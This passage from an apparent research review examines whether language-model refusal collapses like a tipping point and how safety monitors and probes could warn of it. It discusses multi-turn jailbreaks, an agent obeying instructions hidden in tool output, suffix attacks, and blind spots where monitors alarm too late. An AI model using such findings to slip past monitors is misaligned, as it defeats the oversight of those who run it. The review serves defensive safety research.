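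The double well is an analogy that motivated the regimes. Carson and Reisizadeh give its equation and note that a system with weak noise would spend most of its time near one of two states. They did not estimate the height of a barrier or compare an escape rate with a prediction. They infer several states from clusters in the errors of the single linear rule. But a double well would produce clusters in the system's position, and these errors describe its movements from one sentence to the next. Different kinds of sentences could produce such clusters without a double well.

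Carson and Reisizadeh's misinformation experiment comes closer to a safeguard failure. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 sentences from two models and regularly measured how likely the model was to call a false claim true. Most chains ended with the model almost completely rejecting or accepting the claim, often after a sharp change. A version with three regimes predicted the final outcome with 88 percent accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85 percent for Gemma-7B, though they do not say how many sentences in advance it made these predictions.

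Chance probably did not cause the rapid shifts, although two valleys would fit these outcomes. When Carson and Reisizadeh removed the effect of the misleading prompts from their simulations, the shifts disappeared. The random noise in the fitted model was too weak to produce them on its own.

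## Direct searches for slowing down in language models

A fold should make some signal inside the model fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly as refusal failure approaches. Accumulating evidence or a chance crossing would not be expected to produce this pattern, so measuring the signal well could answer much of the question. No published experiment appears to have tracked the variance, autocorrelation or recovery time of a refusal-related activation up to a refusal failure in enough detail to test this.

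### Twenty-six long dialogues

*From Drift to Snap*, a student paper, comes closest to a direct search for slowing down. It looked for the rise in variance that precedes classical tipping points and did not find one, although 20 of the 21 dialogues that failed did so abruptly.

The data could hardly have shown such a rise. The student saved activations from all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, but only at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the most common breaking point was around turn 10. A dialogue that broke there has only one snapshot clearly before the break, which is too few to calculate a variance over time or a trend in it. Comparing the spread across dialogues at turn 5 with the spread at turn 10 would avoid this problem, but would reliably detect only a large rise. Even with all 21 failed dialogues, and treating the two sets of snapshots as independent, the variance would have to grow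 about 2.1-fold to be significant at the 5 percent level. In the fold equation, it grows that much only late in the approach.

The wide spacing also weakens the claim that the breaks were sharp, because a gradual change over four turns could look like a jump between neighbouring snapshots.

Fourteen of the dialogues tested the ban on contractions, and 12 were jailbreak attempts, all of which succeeded. Since 21 dialogues failed in total, nine of the contraction dialogues failed. The comparison group is therefore only the five contraction dialogues in which the model held out, and it includes no safety dialogues.

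The write-up also reports that activations at turn 5 predicted eventual failure with 71.4 percent accuracy. This matches 10 of the 14 contraction dialogues, the only set with both outcomes. Always guessing failure would be correct for 9 of the 14, or 64.3 percent, one fewer than the prediction got right. Combining two layers raised accuracy to 85.7 percent, or 12 of 14. But 80 layers can form 3,160 pairs, and if the student picked the best pair after seeing the results, that score could easily arise by chance.

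The write-up describes failure as an attractor, a state that draws the system in, because activations from failed dialogues formed three tight clusters while those from dialogues in which the safeguards held were scattered. But the clusters had 16, 4 and 1 members, and a cluster with one member is tight by definition. Clustering also cannot show that activations return after being perturbed, and the student did not perturb them.

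Elapsed time might explain part of the pattern. If most dialogues break near turn 10 and stay broken, the snapshots from before the break come from early turns and those from after it come from late turns. A direction that separates the two groups may then partly measure how long the conversation has run. This could also explain why the direction from the contraction dialogues carried over to the safety dialogues.

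The student calls the work exploratory and presents its findings as hypotheses to test. It found no spike in variance, which is very weak evidence against a fold, and the sharp breaks it did find are equally weak evidence for one.

### Conversations in which accuracy collapses

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran a much larger experiment that measured wrong answers instead of refusals. Each of three models had 30 conversations of 100 turns. Every turn updated something like a budget or a warehouse inventory and asked a question with an exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20, even in conversations whose questions stayed easy. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65 to 71 percent.

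For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also sampled three replies at every turn. The replies became more alike as accuracy fell from 61 to 8 percent, with their similarity score rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the final answers dropped from 0.79 to 0.64, but only after most of the accuracy was gone, and agreement rose between turns 6 and 15.

These results do not rule out critical slowing down. The theory concerns fluctuations that build up over many turns, but replies sampled from the same history share everything up to that turn, so their spread shows only how much noise a single turn adds. Averages over 30 conversations also cannot show whether each one collapsed in a single step. Still, a model can evidently become more consistent while it goes wrong, and an alarm triggered by erratic replies would miss this kind of failure.

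*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports something similar inside models that solve problems over several turns. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the activations converged too early and reversed direction. If activations also converge before a refusal failure, their variance would fall, and an alarm set for rising variance would miss the failure.

### Arguments between people

The most explicit search for slowing down in conversations concerns people. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, models how two speakers stop repairing their misunderstandings. If $q_t$ is the chance that a speaker attempts a repair at turn $t$, then

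$$q_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha q_t - \kappa)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the benefit when both speakers make the effort, $\beta$ is how reliably people choose the more rewarding option, and $\kappa$ is the burden of making the effort. The burden rises as the speakers attach different emotions to the same words, for instance when one says "fine" to mean the matter is settled and the other takes it as surrender.

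Rescaled, this equation is the same as the tanh example of feedback through the text, with $k = \alpha\beta/4$. Two stable states can exist only if $\alpha\beta$ is greater than 4. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, repair collapses when the cost passes 1.27 and returns only when it drops below 0.73. The share of a small deviation that survives one turn is 0.17 at a cost of 1, 0.48 at 1.2, and 1 at the fold. Variance and autocorrelation should therefore rise before the collapse, mostly when it is close.

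Litchiowong tested this on 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack and 263 of which stayed civil. Litchiowong calculated variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in moving windows of five turns, then used Kendall's tau to measure their trend over the last five turns before the attack or the civil ending.

| Indicator | Average trend before an attack | Average trend before a civil ending |
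|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference in emotional meaning | −0.200 | −0.054 |
| Variance of the difference in vocabulary | −0.327 | −0.125 |
| Variance of conciliatory replies | −0.129 | −0.010 |
| Autocorrelation of the difference in vocabulary | +0.081 | −0.061 |

All four differences between the groups are statistically significant. But the three variances fell, and fell faster before an attack, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Litchiowong proposes that variance peaks earlier and then drops as the conversation settles into its new state. If so, an earlier window should catch the rise, but when Litchiowong moved the window back two or three turns, the groups no longer differed significantly in the variance of emotional meaning.

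Only the autocorrelation moved in the predicted direction. Estimates from five-turn windows are extremely noisy, so the result depends on averaging over hundreds of discussions.

A second dataset, 1,169 discussions from the Reddit forum Change My View, gave weaker results. The variance of emotional meaning showed no significant difference. The only significant indicator was based on the absence of hostility, and it had not been significant in the Wikipedia data.

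The effects are also too small to forecast a single conversation. Trends in the variance of emotional meaning differ by 0.26 standard deviations between conversations that ended in an attack and those that stayed civil. If the trends follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation that ended in an attack has a steeper fall than a randomly chosen civil one about 57 percent of the time. A live monitor could not use this indicator either, because its description of each speaker uses words from the whole conversation, including later turns.

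The study used language models only to label what people had written, so it contains no evidence about refusal. Its equation might still describe a chat model if each refusal makes the next one more likely, but someone would first have to measure whether this feedback is strong enough to create two stable states.

### Sampling temperature as the control parameter

Physicists have measured slower recovery in language models when they vary the sampling temperature. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) first reported this for GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models without safety training. A 2026 revision focuses on a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia.

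They generated 10,000 texts at each temperature, replaced every word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly the position of one proper noun predicts the positions of others further along. This correlation never disappears at low temperatures, where the model repeats itself, and soon vanishes at high temperatures, where it writes gibberish. Near a temperature of 1, it falls as a power law, roughly as distance to the power −0.2, so a tenfold increase in distance lowers it by about 37 percent. The texts also showed critical slowing down in the literal sense near that temperature, because the share of proper nouns took longer to settle at its long-run value.

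A power law alone does not establish a critical point. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built artificial languages in which a topic branches into subtopics and finally into words. They could calculate the exact probability of every next word, so imperfect training could not affect the result. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tried, and the exponent changed smoothly, with no apparent critical temperature.

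The shape of the tree explains this. Suppose each step along the branches multiplies the correlation by 0.9. Two words at distance $r$ in the text are about $2\log_2 r$ steps apart on the tree, because doubling the distance in the text adds only two steps. The correlation is then about $0.9^{2\log_2 r} = r^{-0.30}$. An exponential decline along the tree becomes a power law in the text without any critical temperature.

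The challenge addresses only part of the evidence for a transition. Nakaishi and colleagues also found slow relaxation, and that the total correlation kept growing with text length at temperatures below about 1. Kühn and Rosenow accept that real models may have a critical point. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) found a genuine transition in another artificial language, whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols.

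*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports a transition from meaningful text to nonsense in Qwen 2.5 models, at the same temperature for every size. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found a marked change at a temperature of about 0.5, but the same kind of change appeared in a model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores context. This suggests the change is a gradual crossover, because words that do not influence one another cannot produce a collective transition.

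Even if this transition is real, it separates repetition from gibberish, not refusal from compliance. The temperature normally stays fixed during a conversation, so pressure from a user does not move the model towards the critical point. The finding could still matter for monitoring. If ordinary text is always close to a critical point, some measurements will be correlated over long spans in every conversation, and a further rise in autocorrelation would be harder to detect.

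### A test that could detect a fold

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) have already done a comparable experiment on a drone, described in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. They flew a small four-propeller drone 247 times with 0, 10 or 15 percent of a propeller blade missing. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 percent damage, and occasionally at 15 percent in demanding conditions. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds was higher with 10 percent damage than with none in about 59 percent of random pairings, and higher with 15 percent damage than with none in about 76 percent. The drone still flew almost normally at 10 percent damage, so the indicator revealed a weakness that was not apparent from its flight path.

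Like the yeast experiment, this one held the control parameter at fixed levels and compared groups. A refusal experiment could do the same by fixing the amount of pressure, such as the number of compliant examples in the prompt, and letting the conversation run for many turns before increasing the pressure. Each increase should be small, and the conversation should stay on one subject, because a sudden change of subject would add a shock to a test of gradual change. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that abrupt shifts in a conversation were far more likely to make a model contradict itself, while gradual changes were associated with resilience.

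Some of the comparison conversations, in which refusal holds, should have no pressure, to show normal fluctuations. Others should have the same pressure as the conversations that fail, so the researchers would have to choose a level at which roughly half the conversations fail. In Şenol's experiments with full history, accuracy began to fall in the first few turns even in the baseline conversations, which were meant to represent normal behaviour, and in most set-ups no alarm threshold for accuracy could keep false alarms to 5 percent.

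Measurements should come from every turn, at the same position in the prompt, such as the last marker token before the reply. They should also describe one turn at a time. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, calculated 66 measurements for 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Running totals had an average lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.91, compared with 0.17 for measurements of the change from one turn to the next. A running total always includes earlier turns, so its high autocorrelation is not evidence of stability or instability.

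The most direct evidence would come from pushing the model slightly and timing its recovery. An experimenter could copy a conversation at a given turn, steer one copy slightly towards compliance for a few tokens, and let both copies continue without steering. The push must be small enough that the model keeps refusing. On average, the gap between the two refusal projections should shrink to $\varphi$ times its previous size each turn. After three turns, 22 percent of the gap would remain if $\varphi$ is 0.6, and 51 percent if it is 0.8. As growing pressure brings the model closer to a fold, $\varphi$ should approach 1.

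How recovery slows can also help identify the type of bifurcation. In the fold equation, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. According to *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), the rate is proportional to the distance itself near transcritical and several other bifurcations. Suppose the rate falls from 1 without pressure to 0.7 at pressure level 5. If the square-root rule holds over the whole range, the tipping point is near level 10. Under the linear rule, it is near level 17. Measurements at several pressure levels would show which rule fits better.

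Maps of the activation space could supplement the timing measurements. If refusal is losing stability, the refusal basin that Finlayson and colleagues mapped might flatten as the pressure increases. Repeating the maps at each pressure level would show whether it does.

### Turning the pressure down again

Testing for hysteresis requires lowering the pressure as gradually as it was raised, which is difficult because a user's earlier messages stay in the prompt. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, used a helpful method for factual questions, saving each conversation when the model first accepted a false answer and then continuing it separately under different conditions. With the full history, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly. With only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement in the history, it answered 42 correctly. The matching comparisons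 for a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model showed no significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

Shnaidman gradually deleted the turns that contained the pressure. Recovery improved as more were deleted, but it was complete only when all of them were gone.

Steering avoids the problem because an experimenter can return its strength to exactly the old value while the model's replies stay in the conversation. The experimenter would increase steering towards compliance in small steps until refusal fails, then reduce it by the same steps. If refusal returns only at a much lower strength, the compliant replies are probably helping to keep the model compliant. Repeating the procedure more slowly would help to rule out a simple delay. A gap caused by delay would shrink, whereas a gap between two folds would largely remain if noise is weak.

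Even if the gap lasted, the experiment would need the control with neutral turns described earlier, because accumulated evidence can also delay recovery. And steering is artificial pressure, so the result would have to hold in conversations where the pressure comes from a user.

### How many measurements it would take

For a series in which a fraction $\varphi$ of each deviation survives, the standard error of the estimated lag-1 autocorrelation is approximately

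$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements. With $\varphi = 0.6$, the errors are:

| Measurements in the window | Standard error of the autocorrelation | Standard error of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 29% |
| 155 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 9% |

A single conversation of 50 turns is therefore enough for one rough estimate, but a warning requires comparing two estimates. Detecting a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 with 80 percent probability and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm requires about 155 measurements in each of two separate windows. Detecting a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 requires about 710 in each.

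Pooling many short conversations helps, but short series give autocorrelation estimates that are too low. When the true autocorrelation is 0.6, estimates from 20 measurements average about 0.45. Windows of equal length keep this error similar on both sides of the comparison.

Timed recovery also takes many repetitions. If the push is as large as the projection's normal standard deviation and the two copies vary independently afterwards, distinguishing a $\varphi$ of 0.6 from one of 0.8 after three turns takes about 280 pairs of copies at each pressure level. An ecologist could not expect to get that many repetitions, but someone with an open model and a few graphics processors could easily run them.

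Long conversations cannot fully replace many separate ones. By a conservative formula in Schessl's paper, 500 turns with an autocorrelation of 0.94 contain about as much information as 15 independent observations. Turns from the same conversation also share its subject and user. In Schessl's data, 65 links between a measurement and a label seemed significant when every turn counted as independent, but 30 of them lost significance once the analysis allowed for these dependencies. To detect a difference as small as Litchiowong's 0.26 standard deviations, a study would need about 230 conversations that fail and 230 that hold, whereas *From Drift to Snap* had 21 that failed and 5 that held.

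Şenol used simulations that started from 80 percent accuracy to calculate how large a fall in accuracy the detectors could catch. With a single conversation, they reliably caught only falls of about 50 percentage points. With 18 conversations pooled at each turn, they caught falls of 10 points.

Researchers would also have to choose the layer, direction, window length and indicators before looking at the outcomes. If they tested each of 80 layers separately at the 5 percent level, about four would seem significant by chance. They should decide what counts as a positive result when variance and autocorrelation conflict, since *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) warns that variance can fall near a bifurcation when data are scarce.

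A negative result would be convincing only if the same analysis could detect a real fold. Researchers could check this by running the analysis on a simulated fold with the same number of turns, the same noise and the same measurements. A single simulation would not be enough, because in complex systems with many variables the indicators may appear only very close to the bifurcation, even when the tipping mechanism is the same as in a simple system (*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, 2026).

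## The difference between detecting a failure and warning of it

Even without a fold, a probe might learn to recognise an activation pattern that regularly precedes refusal failure. But most published scores for such probes do not measure whether the alarm came before or after the failure.

The usual score is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one failed response and one healthy response at random, and let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the monitor's scores for them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the definition as

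$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as in Dylewsky's tests of networks trained on the Ising model, but AUROC does not depend on when a monitor's score rises. A monitor that runs while the model writes scores every token, and evaluators often keep only the highest score for each response. If a reply turns harmful at token 200, a monitor whose score peaks at token 150 and one whose score peaks at token 450 can have the same AUROC, but only the first leaves time to stop the reply before it turns harmful.

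In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested how much two monitors with the same AUROC can differ in when they raise an alarm. They made two artificial versions of each of three probes, one by shuffling the token scores within every response and the other by lowering every score except the highest. Both versions kept the original probe's AUROC, which was at least 0.998. Among failing responses that set off an alarm, the alarm came before the failure began in about 95 percent of cases with the shuffled versions and in 1 or 2 percent with the others.

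A much cruder rule also scored well, although it can never give a warning because it flags only the last token of a response that hits the length limit. Every failing response in their data ran to that limit, so the rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models they studied.

Medicine has the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite Kamran and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had started tests or treatment. Its predictions may have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

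*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that its monitor needed only the first 18 percent of a response on average. A response can already be harmful by then, so this figure doesn't show whether the monitor warned of the failure or detected it after it had begun.

### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose a procedure called PREWARN for any failure that begins at an identifiable token. It requires someone to mark the onset in every failing response. The evaluator then fixes the alarm threshold on separate validation data. If $\beta$ is the largest acceptable share of healthy responses with an alarm, the threshold is

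$$\tau^* = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{\text{healthy responses with an alarm at threshold } \tau}{\text{all healthy responses}} \le \beta\right\}$$

Once the threshold is fixed, the evaluator runs the monitor on new responses and compares its alarms with the onsets. The detection rate is the share of failing responses that trigger at least one alarm. Among those responses, the early-warning rate is the share whose first alarm comes before the onset, and the lead is the median distance from the first alarm to the onset.

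Suppose four responses fail at token 1,000. Three have their first alarms at tokens 700, 900 and 1,100, and the fourth has none. The detection rate is 75 percent, because three of the four failures have an alarm. The early-warning rate is 67 percent, because two of those three alarms come before the failure. The lead across the three is 100 tokens, counting the late alarm as −100.

Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens just before the onset that a monitor flags. A monitor can raise its coverage by flagging more tokens everywhere, so De Negri and colleagues compare it with the share flagged earlier in the same responses.

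Some alarms will precede the onset by luck. The protocol measures this with a monitor that flags tokens at random, each with the same small probability, chosen to use up the same false-alarm budget as the other monitors. For healthy responses of 500 tokens and a budget of 5 percent, that probability is about one in 10,000. How often these random alarms come early depends only on where the onsets occur.

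### Repetition loops in three models

In the case study, the failure is that a model starts repeating itself and continues until it runs out of tokens. De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On the main test prompts, 3 to 9 percent of responses ended in a loop, depending on the model. They trained probes to respond from 256 tokens before a loop begins. A frozen probe reads the model's own activations, while an adapted probe is trained together with small changes to the layers below it, so those layers must run a second time.

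The table gives the early-warning rate and the median position of the first alarm, with the false-alarm rate limited to 5 percent. The text rule, which measures how much of the recent text repeats itself, had the highest or nearly the highest early-warning rate of the six untrained rules.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25%, 985 tokens after onset | 34%, 632 after | 17%, 1,254 after |
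| Text rule | 30%, 148 after | 36%, 231 after | 20%, 192 after |
| Frozen probe | 66%, 172 before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| Adapted probe | 72%, 232 before | 58%, 182 before | 39%, 44 after |

The probes warned before most loops in Apertus and Llama, with median leads of 137 to 232 tokens. In Mistral, they mostly detected loops that had already begun. Consistent with this, the frozen probe flagged tokens about three times as often just before a loop began as earlier in the response in Apertus and Llama, but slightly less often in Mistral.

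AUROC would have been a poor guide to these differences. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe by AUROC on the validation data, and this ranking agreed only weakly with warning coverage on the test data (Kendall's tau 0.33). Ranking them by warning coverage on the validation data agreed much more closely (tau 0.94).

The paper concludes that no untrained rule warned much more often than random alarms. That is true of the early-warning rate, but this rate excludes responses without an alarm, so it doesn't reflect that random alarms went off in only about a third of the loops. Across all loops in Apertus, the untrained text rule warned before about 28 percent, random alarms before 8 percent and the frozen probe before 66 percent. The text rule is therefore more useful than the paper's conclusion suggests, though it warned much less often than the probe.

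The definition of the onset also puts text-only rules at a disadvantage. De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first pass through the loop, before anything has repeated. A rule that uses only the text cannot detect the loop until the second pass, so even its earliest detection counts as late.

Length may explain some of the probes' success. In Apertus and Llama, most healthy responses have finished by the time loops usually start, so a probe could improve its score by flagging any long response. On Llama, the adapted probe flagged long healthy responses about as often as it flagged looping responses well before the loop began.

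The warnings became less reliable on competitive programming and medical reasoning prompts, which the probes had not seen in training. The frozen probes' early-warning rates fell to 46 percent on Apertus, 20 percent on Llama and 12 percent on Mistral, and the median first alarm came after the loop began on all three. The adapted probes did better overall, but their performance varied. On Llama, one adapted probe warned before 95 percent of the programming loops it caught but 2 percent of the medical ones.

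Part of this drop may come from the threshold. On the new prompts, the frozen probes raised false alarms in 0.3 percent of healthy responses, far below the 5 percent allowed, so the old threshold had in effect become stricter. On the familiar prompts, lowering the allowed rate to 1 percent reduced the early-warning rates to 43, 18 and 8 percent, close to the rates on the new prompts. Resetting the threshold for each kind of prompt might recover many of the warnings, though with more false alarms.

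These loops are not refusal failures. Nobody was attacking the model, the onset was visible in the finished text, and the failure was common enough to supply hundreds of examples. De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. Their result shows that activations can signal an abrupt failure in advance in some models, but the lead times for loops don't show how early a refusal failure would be visible.

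### Where a refusal failure begins

Applying PREWARN to refusal requires defining the onset of failure, and researchers disagree about where to put it. Suppose a model declines in its first 10 tokens, offers at token 11 to explain anyway, and gives the first usable instruction in a sentence that runs from token 40 to token 65. An alarm at token 30 is 19 tokens late if the onset is the first compliant token, 10 tokens early if it is the start of the harmful sentence, and 35 tokens early if it is the end of that sentence.

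Each of these choices has some justification. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, place the onset at the first character of the harmful passage and ignore any refusal before it. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that single words are unreliable markers because whether they are harmful depends on context. It labels the text up to the end of each sentence and places the onset at the start of the sentence that makes the text so far unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, time alarms against the end of the sentence that makes the text unsafe, because such a sentence typically opens with neutral words.

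Papers differ as much in how they treat early alarms. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm before the harmful sentence as on time. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts it as a miss, because the first alarm must fall inside the sentence to be a hit, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes alarms before the first unsafe token as premature.

A monitor may also have very little text in which to give a warning. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the main training set that Lenin and colleagues used, 97.8 percent were harmful from the first token. By contrast, *Kelp* (2025) reports that the first harmful word appeared among the first ten tokens in only 1.25 percent of samples. The two figures come from different datasets and also measure different things, since a reply can start complying at once but not reach a harmful word until later. If the 97.8 percent figure is typical, a monitor has to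 warn from the prompt or from earlier turns.

A monitor that classifies only the prompt can appear to warn of failures very early, but it raises the alarm just as early when the model refuses. Lenin and colleagues tested their first monitor on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly because it had learned to classify the prompt and ignore the reply. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count any attempted jailbreak as a positive case, while others count only successful ones. Datasets of the first kind reward monitors that ignore the reply. Comparison conversations in which the model kept refusing would reveal the false alarms, which is another reason to include them.

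In longer conversations the onset of failure is a turn, and how a study defines that turn can determine whether the alarm comes before or after it. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three classifiers to judge every reply and defined the onset as the first turn that at least two of them labeled harmful. In conversations that averaged only about five turns, its detector raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the onset. With the same detector and conversations, the alarm came an average of 1.54 turns before the onset when all three classifiers had to agree, and 1.53 turns after it when one was enough.

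Onset could also be defined as the first turn of a drift, such as the gradual slide away from the assistant character that *The Assistant Axis* describes. But dating the start of a gradual drift requires a cutoff on an internal measurement, so a monitor that reads the same measurement would be evaluated partly against its own signal. An alarm halfway through the drift would also count as late, even if the model had not yet written anything harmful.

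For preventing harm, the most sensible point to count as the onset of failure is the start of the first harmful passage, because the software can still discard everything before it. Also recording the first compliant token would show how much of the warning's lead time comes from defining the onset this way.

A researcher could also define the onset as the point in a reply where most possible continuations become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues use a similar measure to train their monitor, sampling 16 continuations from a partial reply and averaging how harmful they are. The share of harmful continuations corresponds to the chance that the ball in the two-valley landscape reaches the other valley, so this definition would suit a test of whether refusal has two stable states. However, it would take a lot of compute, and the continuations would have to come from the monitored model, whereas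 Kavumba and colleagues used four other models.

A short delay in detecting unsafe text does not always matter. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports that recent monitors flag unsafe text a median of 5 to 7 tokens after it begins, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A service that delayed its display by 20 tokens could stop many of those replies before the user saw the harmful part. Early warning matters more when someone wants to steer the model back to refusing, or when the model's output triggers actions immediately.

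### When failures are rare

The evaluations above contain many failures, while in ordinary use refusal failures may be very rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of healthy conversations that raise a false alarm. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

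Suppose one conversation in 10,000 fails, and the monitor catches 90 percent of failures with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 failures but also raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2 percent of its alarms are real. Reading the 90 percent as the chance that an alarm is real would commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
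|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

A much larger share of alarms is real when failures are common. *StepShield* (2026) describes a monitor of AI agents that detected 95.4 percent of failures and had a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent. Because 8.1 percent of the test cases were failures, 60 percent of its alarms were real. A detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 7.6 percent when 2 percent of cases were attacks and 0.4 percent when one in 1,000 was. At the 2 percent rate, precision was 11.7 percent when the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 percent when they were deliberately difficult. A monitor for refusal failure would encounter difficult harmless cases whenever people discussed dangerous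 subjects for legitimate reasons.

Gao calculates that a 5 percent false-alarm rate per check gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A monitor with a 5 percent limit per reply could therefore interrupt two in five healthy ten-turn conversations, so the limit should apply to the whole conversation.

A high AUROC does not guarantee any detections at a strict threshold. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed at least once.

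Strict thresholds are also hard to set. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below $f$ needs at least $\log 0.05/\log(1-f)$ independent healthy cases, by the formula Gao uses. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5 percent and about 30,000 for 0.01 percent.

The loop experiment suggests that a strict threshold removes early warnings before it removes detections. At a 1 percent false-alarm budget, the frozen probes still caught 89 to 98 percent of loops, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started in all three models. A monitor for rare refusal failures might need a budget a hundred times smaller.

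A loose threshold can still work if an alarm only triggers a second, slower check. If that check confirmed 90 percent of the real alarms in the example and 1 percent of the false ones, 81 real alarms and about 500 false ones would remain, so about one in seven would be real. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, but in practice both would probably be wrong about some of the same conversations.

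## What trained probes and activation trajectories can foresee

A probe can give a warning before the model starts its reply, at the first token, or partway through. To predict a refusal failure, the probe has to distinguish harmful requests the model will comply with from those it will refuse.

### Before the reply begins

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32. In one test, they gave the model malicious and benign prompts from a dataset called WildJailbreak, with an instruction to refuse the malicious ones. The probe had to predict whether the model would comply or refuse, and it could also abstain. To decide when it should abstain, Ashok and May used separate validation prompts to find the lowest confidence $q$ for which

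$$\frac{\text{correct predictions with confidence of at least } q}{\text{all predictions with confidence of at least } q} \ge 0.9$$

The probe made predictions for the 83 percent of new prompts on which its confidence was high enough, and more than 90 percent of those predictions were correct. The activations at the end of a prompt therefore usually contain enough information to predict refusal.

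They may contain much less information about refusal failure. Suppose that half the prompts are malicious, and that the model refuses 85 percent of these and accepts every benign prompt. A probe that only recognised malicious prompts would predict 92.5 percent of the model's decisions correctly and miss every failure. The reported accuracy does not rule out such a probe. The prompts on which the probe abstained probably include many borderline cases, where a warning would be most useful. The 90 percent threshold is reliable only if new prompts resemble the validation prompts, which an attacker has no reason to ensure.

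Ashok and May also used multiple-choice questions to test how early in the prompt the information appears. Probes applied to tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose steadily and jumped near the last tokens. Confidence meanwhile fell slightly, so a probe applied too early can be wrong without its confidence being low.

Biroli's probe, which read the same position, is better evidence on whether probes can predict failure. It predicted how often different versions of the same harmful request would succeed, so detecting that a request was harmful would not have been enough.

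Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that earlier tokens in a prompt are a better place to look for refusal signals than the last one. They ran a small Qwen model on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused to explain the cake. Across 40 pairs, copying worked best in the middle layers, at the harmful word and the tokens just after it. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly returned at the last one.

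This matters for adversarial suffixes because a model processes text from left to right. Text after the harmful word can change the activations at the last token but not those at the harmful word itself. Hu and colleagues therefore built a detector, SALO, that uses activations from a range of layers and prompt tokens. They removed examples marked as jailbreaks from its training data and tested it on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. It caught over 85 percent of suffix attacks made with a program called GCG and over 97 percent of those made with AutoDAN, which writes more natural-sounding prompts. They had set the threshold to flag 10 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. They expect far fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

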